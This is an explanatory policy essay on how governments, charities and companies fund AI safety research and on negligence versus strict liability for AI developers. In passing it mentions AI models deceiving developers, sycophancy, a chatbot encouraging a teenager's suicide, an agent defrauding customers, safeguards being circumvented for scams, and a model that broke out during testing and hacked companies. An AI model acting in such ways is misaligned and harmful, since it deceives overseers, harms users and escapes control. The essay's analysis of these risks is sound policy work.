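The answer also depends on how computing power is split at the start. If capability research has more than about 64 percent of it, slowing that research slightly causes so little delay that it is always the better source of extra computing power for safety. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 was not for serving paying customers. He concludes that Anthropic should take the extra computing power from capability research. His conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because the 73 percent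 includes computing for free users and the company's internal use.

Gan also finds that safety research should come early, because what researchers learn at the start reduces every later risk. In his best customer-funded plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and returns to 5 percent about halfway through development. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent.

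This fall follows from Gan's assumptions and is not a forecast. He took the 75 percent starting chance of catastrophe from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that chance to 40 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent instead, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14 percent. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when development does. In a version of the model where the danger continues, a simpler plan with fixed shares leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent.

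Gan's assumptions also allow an estimate of what safety research might achieve with a third of research budgets. In his starting split, safety gets 5 of the 55 percentage points that go to research. Raising that to a third would multiply its computing power by 3.7, but safety researchers would learn only about 46 percent faster. The gain is smaller because Gan assumes that half of their learning needs no dedicated computing power and that extra computing power has diminishing returns for the other half. These are guesses too, but diminishing returns are likely in any field that grows this fast.

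### Taxing AI chips to pay for it

Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. He repeated the idea in his interview with Gilson but has not suggested a rate. The tax would raise money from the companies whose work creates the risk and slightly discourage that work by making it more expensive.

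The tax could fund a large research programme, but it probably couldn't raise the sums in Jones's model. Suppose a country's AI companies buy $200 billion of chips a year. A 1 percent tax would raise $2 billion, enough for 200 projects at $10 million each. Raising $310 billion would require a 155 percent tax, even if companies kept buying as many chips.

A chip tax is also a crude way to charge for risk. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would pay the same rate as a developer training a dangerous model, and so would safety researchers unless the government exempted them. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that taxing computing power would harm productivity and innovation, and quotes a Brookings study that compares the idea to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. This is a strong objection to a high tax but a much weaker one to a 1 percent tax,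 because the research would need to achieve only a little to justify the cost.

Lawmakers who propose taxing AI may want the money for something other than safety research. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill in the House of Representatives that would tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The tax would apply if AI caused mass unemployment, and the money would fund jobs.

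Governments could also use the tax system to make safety research cheaper. Eyal and Arbel (2025) argue in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* that tax policy could become a powerful tool for making AI safer. In March 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25 percent tax credit for companies' research on AI security and responsible development (Axios 2025). To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before and publish its findings.

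Those conditions make the credit better than a general subsidy, because rivals could use the results and a company could not claim it for maintaining its current spending. But a 25 percent credit may be too small for the research that companies neglect most. In the earlier example of the five developers, it would cut the project's cost from $10 million to $7.5 million, but the result is worth only $6 million to each developer, so none would pay for it alone. A developer would need a credit of more than 40 percent to gain from doing so.

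## How governments fund safety research

A tax credit lets companies choose the research. Governments that want to choose it themselves, or to fund people outside AI companies, can use grants, directed programmes, their own institutes, computing power or prizes.

### What each way of paying suits

Open grants suit problems that nobody knows how to solve. The funder describes the problems, researchers propose projects, and reviewers choose among them, so the funder can back many unrelated ideas at once. But the results may never fit together into something a developer can use.

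In a directed programme, a manager sets a technical goal, pays teams to work on parts of it and can end work that no longer helps. This approach suits a large tool that several teams must build together. But it depends heavily on the manager, because a badly chosen goal can waste the whole budget instead of one grant.

Government institutes with their own researchers suit work that needs unreleased models or secret information, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. But they struggle to compete on pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts needed for such testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

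Free computing power helps researchers who can't afford large experiments. It doesn't pay their salaries or let them study models that developers keep private.

Prizes work best when judges can easily recognise a solution. In 2025 DARPA, a US military research agency, awarded $4 million to the winner of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for software that uses AI to find and repair security flaws. The organisers had planted many of the flaws, so they could count how many each team found. Judges could not use this method in a contest to prove that a model has no hidden goals. Contestants also have to pay their costs before they know who will win. If five equally good teams compete for $10 million, each would win $2 million on average, so a team with costs of $3 million would stay out unless it had something else to gain.

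### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and does its own safety research, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project is mainly an open grant fund, though it also offers computing power and advice from AISI's researchers. It funds research on designing AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions and on stopping systems that do. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers in any country could apply.

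UK AISI's *How to apply* describes a two-stage selection process. Applicants first sent a short proposal, which AISI judged on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on whether the team could deliver it. Those who passed had four weeks to write a full application with help from an AISI researcher. A panel that excluded this researcher then made the final assessment, which was sensible because the researcher might favour a proposal they had helped improve.

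UK AISI's fund for alignment research received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, with winners from eight countries. The fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million by the time the government announced the winners in February 2026.

The average grant was therefore about £450,000. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at that average would have cost about £18 million more. The reviewers may have thought some of them weren't worth funding at all, but the numbers suggest that the field could have absorbed somewhat more money in 2026 without a sharp fall in quality.

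AISI describes three of the projects:

- LawZero, a non-profit organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Economists including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour, and what happens when its designers decide what it remembers and forgets.
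- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Predictable training might let developers steer a model away from unwanted behaviour.

This is mostly the exploratory work that Trout expects companies to neglect. But it is hard to keep capability research out. The Stanford team, for example, will also test whether a change to part of the model's internal design speeds up training and improves performance.

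Some of the fund's rules fit exploratory research badly. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects funded directly by AISI last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. The government's institute therefore wanted the quickest results, although patience is supposed to be an advantage of public money. Annual budgets may be the reason. AISI allowed exceptions to the time limit and let grants pay for PhD students, but it excluded spending on training. It also normally paid teams only after they had done the work, which is harder for small independent teams than for universities, since they are less able to wait a month for money.

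It is too early to judge the project by its results. AISI's announcement describes what the 60 teams planned to do, and many of the longer projects will run into 2027 or 2028. Each team must give AISI a final report, but the rules on publishing findings vary by project and funder. The case for public funding is much weaker if a team keeps its findings private.

The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer, but it apparently never did. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. UK AISI's *Grants* describes smaller earlier schemes, including one that funded 20 projects on risks to wider society and a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. But irregular rounds make it harder to build a larger field, because a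 researcher who left another field for a one-year alignment grant may have to leave alignment research when the grant ends.

### Public money and company money

Governments, companies and charities jointly fund the Alignment Project, although it is often described as government funding. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister called it a "funding consortium" (Narayan, 2026). Its public funders include AISI, two British research agencies and bodies in Canada and Australia. Its private funders include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and several philanthropic organisations.

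The announcements give enough figures to set an upper limit on the public share of the £27 million, though they do not break down the total by funder. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, which leaves at most £21.4 million of public money. At the launch, the UK government also said that Amazon would provide up to £5 million in computing credit. If the total includes all of that credit, the public share is at most £16.4 million, or about 61 percent. The true share must be lower still, because Anthropic, Microsoft and the philanthropic funders also gave money or other support.

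A fairly small public contribution attracted a good deal of private money. A common fund also partly avoids the free-rider problem, since each company can see that others are paying.

Corporate funding raises the concern that companies will influence research into the dangers of their own products. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that OpenAI's grant does not affect how the fund selects projects and only increases the number of expert-vetted proposals the fund can afford. OpenAI joined after the applicants had written their proposals, which supports this claim. At the average grant size, OpenAI's money pays for about 12 projects.

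OpenAI's promise is stricter than the fund's own rules, which let each funder score applications by its own criteria. Another company could use that freedom to favour research that helps its products. Instead of a grant, for-profit applicants may also receive investment in return for shares, and investors have a reason to keep commercially valuable findings private.

A company can also influence research without asking for anything. A researcher who expects to need OpenAI's money next year might avoid a project that would embarrass the company. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Alignment Project. The fund could reduce the risk by having companies commit money several years in advance and by removing their right to score proposals.

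Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field, even without company money. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists an advisory board that includes Bengio, whose organisation won a grant, a Google DeepMind researcher, and Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These connections are not evidence of favouritism, because expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals. Still, a fund that barred everyone with such connections would lose many of the people best able to advise it.

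OpenAI gives a plausible reason for wanting outside research. Its own researchers have the models and computing power to work on methods close to those in use today. If today's methods don't work on more advanced systems, the field will need ideas that companies had little reason to develop. This is also a good argument for public funding, because governments can keep paying for ideas after companies lose interest in them.

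### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research through managers with unusual freedom to change course. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 and will end in late 2027. The programme is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project and is directed toward a single technical goal.

The original goal was to let people use powerful AI without having to trust it. Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a power grid. People first write a mathematical model of the grid and define what counts as safe, such as a maximum chance of a blackout. The AI then has to supply the controller and a proof that the controller is safe by that definition. A simple, trusted program checks the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. The guarantee is only as good as the model of the grid, so people still have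 to examine the model carefully.

ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" of this kind. It has since changed the programme several times. In November 2025 the director, David Dalrymple, cancelled a competition for teams to develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway, because they had improved so quickly. He thought he probably would not have chosen any of the applicants.

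ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into the tools for writing models and checking proofs. It then dropped a second competition, for uses in physical systems such as power grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's assumption that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available had proved wrong. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to help AI agents produce software with proofs that it works correctly, starting with cybersecurity.

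Cancelling the competition was probably right. An ordinary grant scheme might have spent the £18 million on abilities that developers were about to produce at their own expense, which would have been a clear case of the displacement problem. But the applicants lost the work they had put into their proposals, and researchers may hesitate to prepare proposals for a funder that cancels so late.

The programme has also moved away from its original purpose. Verified software would protect hospitals and power grids from attacks by people using AI, and perhaps from AI agents acting on their own, but it would do less to make the AI models themselves behave as intended. Dalrymple also expected developers to use the programme's tools to train models in mathematical reasoning, which he called a win for both sides. A funder trying not to accelerate AI should count that as a drawback, though Dalrymple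 argues that a proof checker is much harder for a model in training to fool than ordinary tests.

Funding research entirely from taxes does not guarantee its independence from companies. In September 2026, ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a job at Anthropic and planned to keep both posts. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the committee's chair to the AI minister, called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would prevent commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. A government department had already reviewed the arrangement and approved safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Clifford resigned as chair three days after the letter.

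### Canada and the European Union

Canada announced its own AI safety institute in 2024, with C$50 million over five years. It has also joined the Alignment Project through CIFAR, which runs the institute's research programme and committed C$1 million (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Four Canadian projects each receive C$165,000 for a year, plus computing power, and may be funded for a second year. Using AISI's selection process makes sense for a country funding only a few projects, because finding enough qualified reviewers at home would take time and money.

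The European Union funds safety research partly through contracts. In 2025 the European Commission offered about €9 million for technical help in enforcing its AI Act, including ways to test models for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Contracts suit a regulator that knows which tests it needs, but they leave researchers little room to pursue unexpected ideas. The EU's general research programme, Horizon Europe, also pays for work on trustworthy AI. That category is much broader than technical safety research, so counting all the money spent on it would greatly overstate EU spending on safety.

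### The United States

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023 with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It funded research on AI systems whose designers could support their safety claims with mathematical or experimental evidence. The first awards totalled $10.9 million. The Future of Life Institute complained that year that the NSF was neglecting large-scale risks. The programme partly addressed that complaint but has since ended.

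The main federal body for testing advanced models is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in the 2026 fiscal year, including $10 million for CAISI, according to a letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). FedScoop reports that CAISI received the same amount in each of the two years before. Proposals for its future budget differ a great deal:

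| Budget or proposal | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's funding in fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| A House bill to make CAISI permanent | $20 million |
| The administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| What the House bill's sponsor thinks CAISI will need | About $100 million |

Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed raising the bill's figure to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), shows the increase to $28 million, but starts from $11 million for 2026 instead of $10 million. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million, but the 2026 total included $663 million that Congress had reserved for particular local projects. Without those projects, the cut is 28 percent. None of these figures is final.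 Temporary funding for the government expires on December 11, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the science budgets as unsettled.

More money would not solve all of CAISI's problems. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Other researchers therefore can't learn from those assessments. Transformer also reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their new models that summer listed several weaknesses that AISI had found but none that CAISI had. Funding may explain some of the difference, but so may AISI's closer ties to the rest of its government.

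The future of research outside CAISI is less certain. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told Congress in July that federal research funding would fall in 2027, while the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science. The $5 billion is 500 times CAISI's 2026 budget and will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. It is meant to help scientists use AI rather than to make AI safe, although a few projects might do both.

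The overall decline may be smaller than the administration wants. It asked for a 57 percent cut to the NSF in 2026, but lawmakers agreed on $8.8 billion, only slightly below the previous year's $9.1 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. But a budget doesn't guarantee that researchers receive the money. Members of Congress questioned Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. The administration has also proposed letting political appointees choose which projects to fund. The evidence from medicine that expert panels can recognise promising research would then be a poor guide to how well the government chooses.

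### Compared with charities and companies

Governments spend little on safety research compared with what some charities and companies now spend. In July 2026 one organisation, Resolution, received a philanthropic grant of $160 million. The table converts pounds to dollars at the rate OpenAI used for its grant. Anthropic's figure comes from the earlier rough estimate of its spending on computing for safety research.

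| Funding | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 |
| Alignment Project, including private money | $36 million | First round |
| Safeguarded AI | $79 million | 2024 to 2027 |
| Grant to Resolution | $160 million | Awarded in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's computing for safety research | About $360 million | First half of 2026 |

The grant to Resolution is larger than both British programmes together. Philanthropic funding was much smaller two years earlier. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Open Philanthropy supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy was then the largest philanthropic funder in the field, and also Transformer's main funder. If the estimate of Anthropic's spending is right, the company spends the equivalent of the Alignment Project's whole budget in about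 two and a half weeks.

Governments still have reason to fund safety research, because a few donors with similar views may all neglect the same problems, and companies choose research that they can use. A government entering the field now should look for work that these richer funders leave out. Adding $10 million to a popular line of research funded at Anthropic's scale would change little, while the same sum could pay for about 17 grants the size of the Alignment Project's average.

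### What the money buys when AI does the research

Until recently, money for safety research mostly bought researchers' time, and the small number of specialists limited how much a funder could usefully spend. AI agents have begun to ease that limit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

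For problems like these, a funder can buy more attempts by paying for computing power, without waiting years for universities to train more researchers or hiring them away from other safety work. The word "well-characterized" in the title is an important qualification, because the agents could test each idea against a score that people had already designed. Nobody has an equally good score for the chance that a much more capable model will deceive its developer about something important.

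AI is also worse than humans at deciding which research deserves money. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model's margin over chance was little more than a third of the human margin. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it. The experts may be wrong about some proposals, but funders do not yet have a better standard.

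AI agents could make grant schemes harder to run. If they help researchers write convincing proposals, a fund that used to receive 800 applications might receive several thousand, and it couldn't safely leave the first selection to a model. Governments may therefore achieve most by paying people to choose problems, design good tests and review proposals, and then buying the computing power for agents to search for solutions. Prizes also become more attractive where good tests exist, because agents make them cheaper to enter.

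The prospect of cheaper research is also a reason to delay some projects, as ARIA did when it cancelled its competition. But the results could then come too late for the models they were meant to make safe. Gan's model also supports doing safety research early. A funder could reasonably wait for better AI to do routine programming, but it should pay now for tests that would show whether an agent's proposed solution works.

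## Negligence and strict liability

Public money can pay researchers to invent a safety test, and liability can give AI developers a reason to run it. Negligence makes developers pay for the harm they cause if they were careless, while strict liability makes them pay even if they were careful.

### One release under both rules

Suppose a developer is ready to release a model that has a 3 percent chance of causing $2 billion of harm to people outside the company. Further testing would cost $40 million and cut the chance to 0.5 percent. Does reasonable care require the testing?

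The best-known way to answer comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant who should have been on board was away, and Hand had to decide whether his absence made the barge's owner partly to blame. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

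B < P × L

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, as most do, P is the reduction in probability. The testing lowers the probability of a $2 billion harm by 2.5 percentage points, which prevents $50 million of expected harm. That is more than the $40 million cost, so a developer that skips the testing is negligent. A further test that cost $30 million and cut the probability from 0.5 to 0.1 percent would prevent only $8 million of expected harm, so reasonable care would not require it.

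In millions of dollars, and assuming that courts apply the formula correctly and every victim recovers in full, the developer's choices look like this:

| Rule | Choice | Cost of testing | Expected damages | Developer's total cost | Expected harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Skip the testing | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Negligence | Test | 40 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Strict liability | Skip the testing | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
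| Strict liability | Test | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

The developer does the testing under either rule. Its reward for testing is larger under negligence, $20 million instead of $10 million, because a careful developer isn't liable. Testing still leaves $10 million of expected harm, a cost that falls on victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability.

### Care and activity levels

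The remaining $10 million also affects how many risks the developer takes. The economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) explains why by separating how carefully people carry out an activity from how much of it they do. Under negligence, careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents they still cause, so they have no financial reason to consider those accidents when deciding whether to take another trip. Under strict liability, every extra trip adds to the damages they expect to pay.

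For a developer, the extra trip might be another model, an earlier release or a new group of customers. Suppose it could release five models a year. Each needs the $40 million of testing and carries $10 million of expected harm afterwards, but some would earn much more than others. In millions of dollars:

| Model | Developer's gain after testing | Remaining expected harm | Gain to society | Released under negligence? | Released under strict liability? |
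|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 35 | 10 | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 20 | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 8 | 10 | −2 | Yes | No |
| E | 3 | 10 | −7 | Yes | No |

The developer releases all five under negligence, and society gains $76 million. Strict liability leads it to drop D and E, which raises society's gain to $85 million.

Shavell's analysis leaves out legal costs, people's dislike of risk and the fairness of the result. The table also leaves out benefits to people who never pay for the models. If each release gave these people $5 million in benefits, D would be worth releasing, but strict liability would still stop it. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability for general-purpose AI. Shavell's answer, in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), is to keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits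 separately. That would work if a government knew which releases deserved the subsidy, but this is hard to know for a technology with so many uses.

Courts could also use negligence to control activity if they judged the decision to release a model as well as the testing before it. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, doubts that they would. When the driver of an SUV hits someone, he writes, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer paper, current law does not treat declining to build or release a model as a reasonable precaution.

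Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law. In his view, courts rarely question a driver's choice of trip because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, and no such custom protects the release of a dangerous model. He cites a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no lawsuit over a model's dangerous behaviour in which the developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it; developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

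He is probably right about extreme cases. If a company released a model it knew to be very dangerous, a jury is unlikely to excuse it on the ground that no further precaution existed. But models D and E do only slightly more harm than good, and a court would need precise figures for profits and remaining risk to see that. Under strict liability the court needs neither figure, because the developer has its own reason to compare them.

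### What counts as reasonable care

Nobody can measure a new model's chance of causing a disaster as precisely as the example requires. Juries may also never see Hand's formula. Under California's standard instructions, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, so lawyers on both sides would try to show what careful developers do.

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a guide from the research organisation RAND, finds that careless developers already face considerable liability, even if lawmakers never pass a law about AI (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024). Courts give a lot of weight to industry custom, so if many developers take a precaution, a court will usually treat skipping it as strong evidence of negligence, unless the developer did something equally rigorous instead. The precautions suggested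 in the guide include testing models for dangerous capabilities, monitoring customers' use for dangerous behaviour, and protecting a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) from theft.

A cautious company can therefore raise the standard for its rivals. When it publishes a safety method and others adopt it, courts may begin to expect the method from everyone. But courts don't have to accept an industry's custom as the standard. In another case about tugs, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tug owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Most of the industry did without radios too, but he ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

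Published safety frameworks give courts a more definite basis for judging whether a developer took reasonable care. Some are general guidance, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Others are developers' own accounts of how they test models and what results would stop a release. A California law, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish such accounts. If a developer breaks its own published rules, plaintiffs can readily argue that it was negligent.

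*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that when a developer violates a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Complying with the statute protects a developer much less, because courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid negligence.

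Expert witnesses would help a jury judge whether the testing was good enough and whether the results justified a release. But independent experts may be hard to find. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many of the field's leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies.

A lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, shows the kind of evidence a jury might hear. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that OpenAI cut the planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o from months to one week to launch a day before a rival Google model. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's own plan would be strong evidence of what it thought reasonable testing required.

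Even with good evidence, the outcome is hard to predict. Courts in different states may reach different conclusions, and juries without technical training apply a very general standard. The RAND paper warns that this uncertainty could make some developers too cautious while others ignore the risk of being sued. It also predicts that many developers and their insurers will settle before a verdict, which would leave later courts with fewer rulings to follow.

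### When the field has few established precautions

Negligence works best in a field with settled practices. Axios notes that victims have a harder task while norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) reports that Kevin Frazier, a legal researcher at the University of Texas, goes further, arguing that it is too early to rely on existing tort law for AI at all.

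Weil sees the same immaturity as a reason for strict liability. Suppose a developer does all the standard testing before releasing a model, and then someone gets around its safeguards and uses it to run an enormous scam. Weil expects the developer to escape liability for negligence, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He argues that in a field with unsolved technical problems, the best existing practices may not be good enough, and the responsible choice may be to wait for better ones.

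The objection is strongest for precautions that nobody has invented yet. Suppose the developer in the example has done its testing and could now spend $3 million on research. The research has an even chance of finding a nearly free way to cut the remaining risk from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, so it would prevent $4 million of harm on average. Under strict liability, the developer would come out $1 million ahead on average by doing the research. Under negligence, it already owes nothing, so the research would save it nothing, and success would give courts one more precaution to expect from it. *The T.J. Hooper* doesn't solve this problem, because the radios in that case already existed.

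Victims can also lose because they cannot prove that the missing precaution would have prevented their harm. In the example, testing would prevent five out of every six accidents, so a victim of an untested model could easily meet the "more likely than not" standard. But suppose another test costs $5 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 3 percent to 2 percent. Skipping it is negligent, because it would prevent $20 million of expected harm. Yet it would prevent only one accident in three, so without other evidence each victim would probably lose, and the developer could pay nothing. On statistics alone, victims can win only if the precaution would have removed more than half of the risk. Under strict liability, they only need to show that the model caused the harm.

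Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when victims faced this kind of difficulty. When a company fails to warn people about a danger, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. He also proposes that clearly unacceptable behaviour by a model, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide, should be enough evidence for a jury to find the developer negligent. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's software.

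This would help many victims, and it would keep the law close to what courts already do. It would help less when a model's mistake looks reasonable, as with a plausible but wrong medical diagnosis. It also wouldn't give careful developers a reason to look for new precautions, since a developer that proves it took care still pays nothing.

Ramakrishnan finds that if a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer has no claim under existing negligence law, because it rarely covers purely financial losses. He suggests a new duty of care to avoid releasing agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person committed them. Strict liability for dangerous activities would not cover such losses by itself, because it also deals mainly with physical harm.

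Liability can even discourage companies from learning about their own models, because test results that reveal a danger may later help victims prove that the company knew about it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain risks as one solution, since a company's knowledge would then matter less. Ramakrishnan thinks it would help only partly, because proof that a company knew about a danger can still lead to punitive damages. He also gives an example in which strict liability makes things worse. When a developer publishes a model's weights instead of running the model on its own servers, victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Unlike strict liability, negligence at least makes a developer that chose the riskier kind of release without a good reason more likely to lose if victims do trace the attack.

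### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands paid contractors to build a reservoir for his mill. The water broke through disused mine shafts beneath it and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands hadn't known about the shafts and had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, made him pay. It reasoned that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land for an unusual use is liable for the harm it causes if it escapes.

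American courts now apply a related rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. They often consult the Restatements of Torts, influential summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. The second Restatement (1977) lists six factors:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm;
- how great the harm would probably be;
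- whether reasonable care could remove the danger;
- how common the activity is;
- whether it suits the place where it happens;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The third Restatement (2010) has only two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

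Weil argues that courts should apply this rule to advanced AI systems that nobody fully understands. Developers would pay for foreseeable harms that arise from what makes those systems dangerous. He prefers this to detailed safety regulations because neither governments nor developers yet know how to make such systems safe. Developers know the most about their own models, so he wants them to have a financial reason to use that knowledge, including by postponing a release.

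Whether frontier models meet the risk condition depends on forecasts that experts dispute. In the running example, a careful developer still leaves a 0.5 percent chance of a $2 billion harm, which a court could reasonably call highly significant, but real models may not carry a comparable risk. The condition also refers to the risk that remains when everyone takes care, and a criminal who uses a model to design a weapon is not taking care. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have rejected similar claims about guns because the danger came from misuse. The rule therefore fits cases where a model does something dangerous on its own better than cases of criminal misuse.

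The common-usage requirement looks easier for Weil to meet, because training frontier models takes so much computing power that he considers it "clearly not" a common activity. Ramakrishnan expects this argument to weaken as more developers acquire dangerous capabilities. The third Restatement's commentary poses a more immediate problem. It treats electricity transmission as a common activity even where a single company does it, because the wires reach most homes. A court could apply the same reasoning to AI models, which few companies train but many people use. Weil would have to answer that training a model is a different activity from supplying it to the public, which is more convincing for unreleased models.

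In a 2018 paper, Shavell argues that courts should drop the common usage condition. He accepts that strict liability should apply only to dangerous activities, but sees no good reason to exempt a dangerous activity because it is common. A common activity can cause more total harm than a rare one, and careful people who take part in it still ignore the harm that their care doesn't prevent. This is a good argument for changing the law, but a trial judge who follows the third Restatement would still have to apply the condition.

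Courts also usually refuse to make manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. This rule could protect a developer that publishes its model's weights. The rule fits less well when customers use a model over the internet, because the model stays on servers the developer controls. The closest match to Rylands's reservoir is probably a model that breaks out during testing, like the Gemini model that hacked three companies in May. The developer still controlled the system, no customer had misused it, and the harm fell on outsiders.

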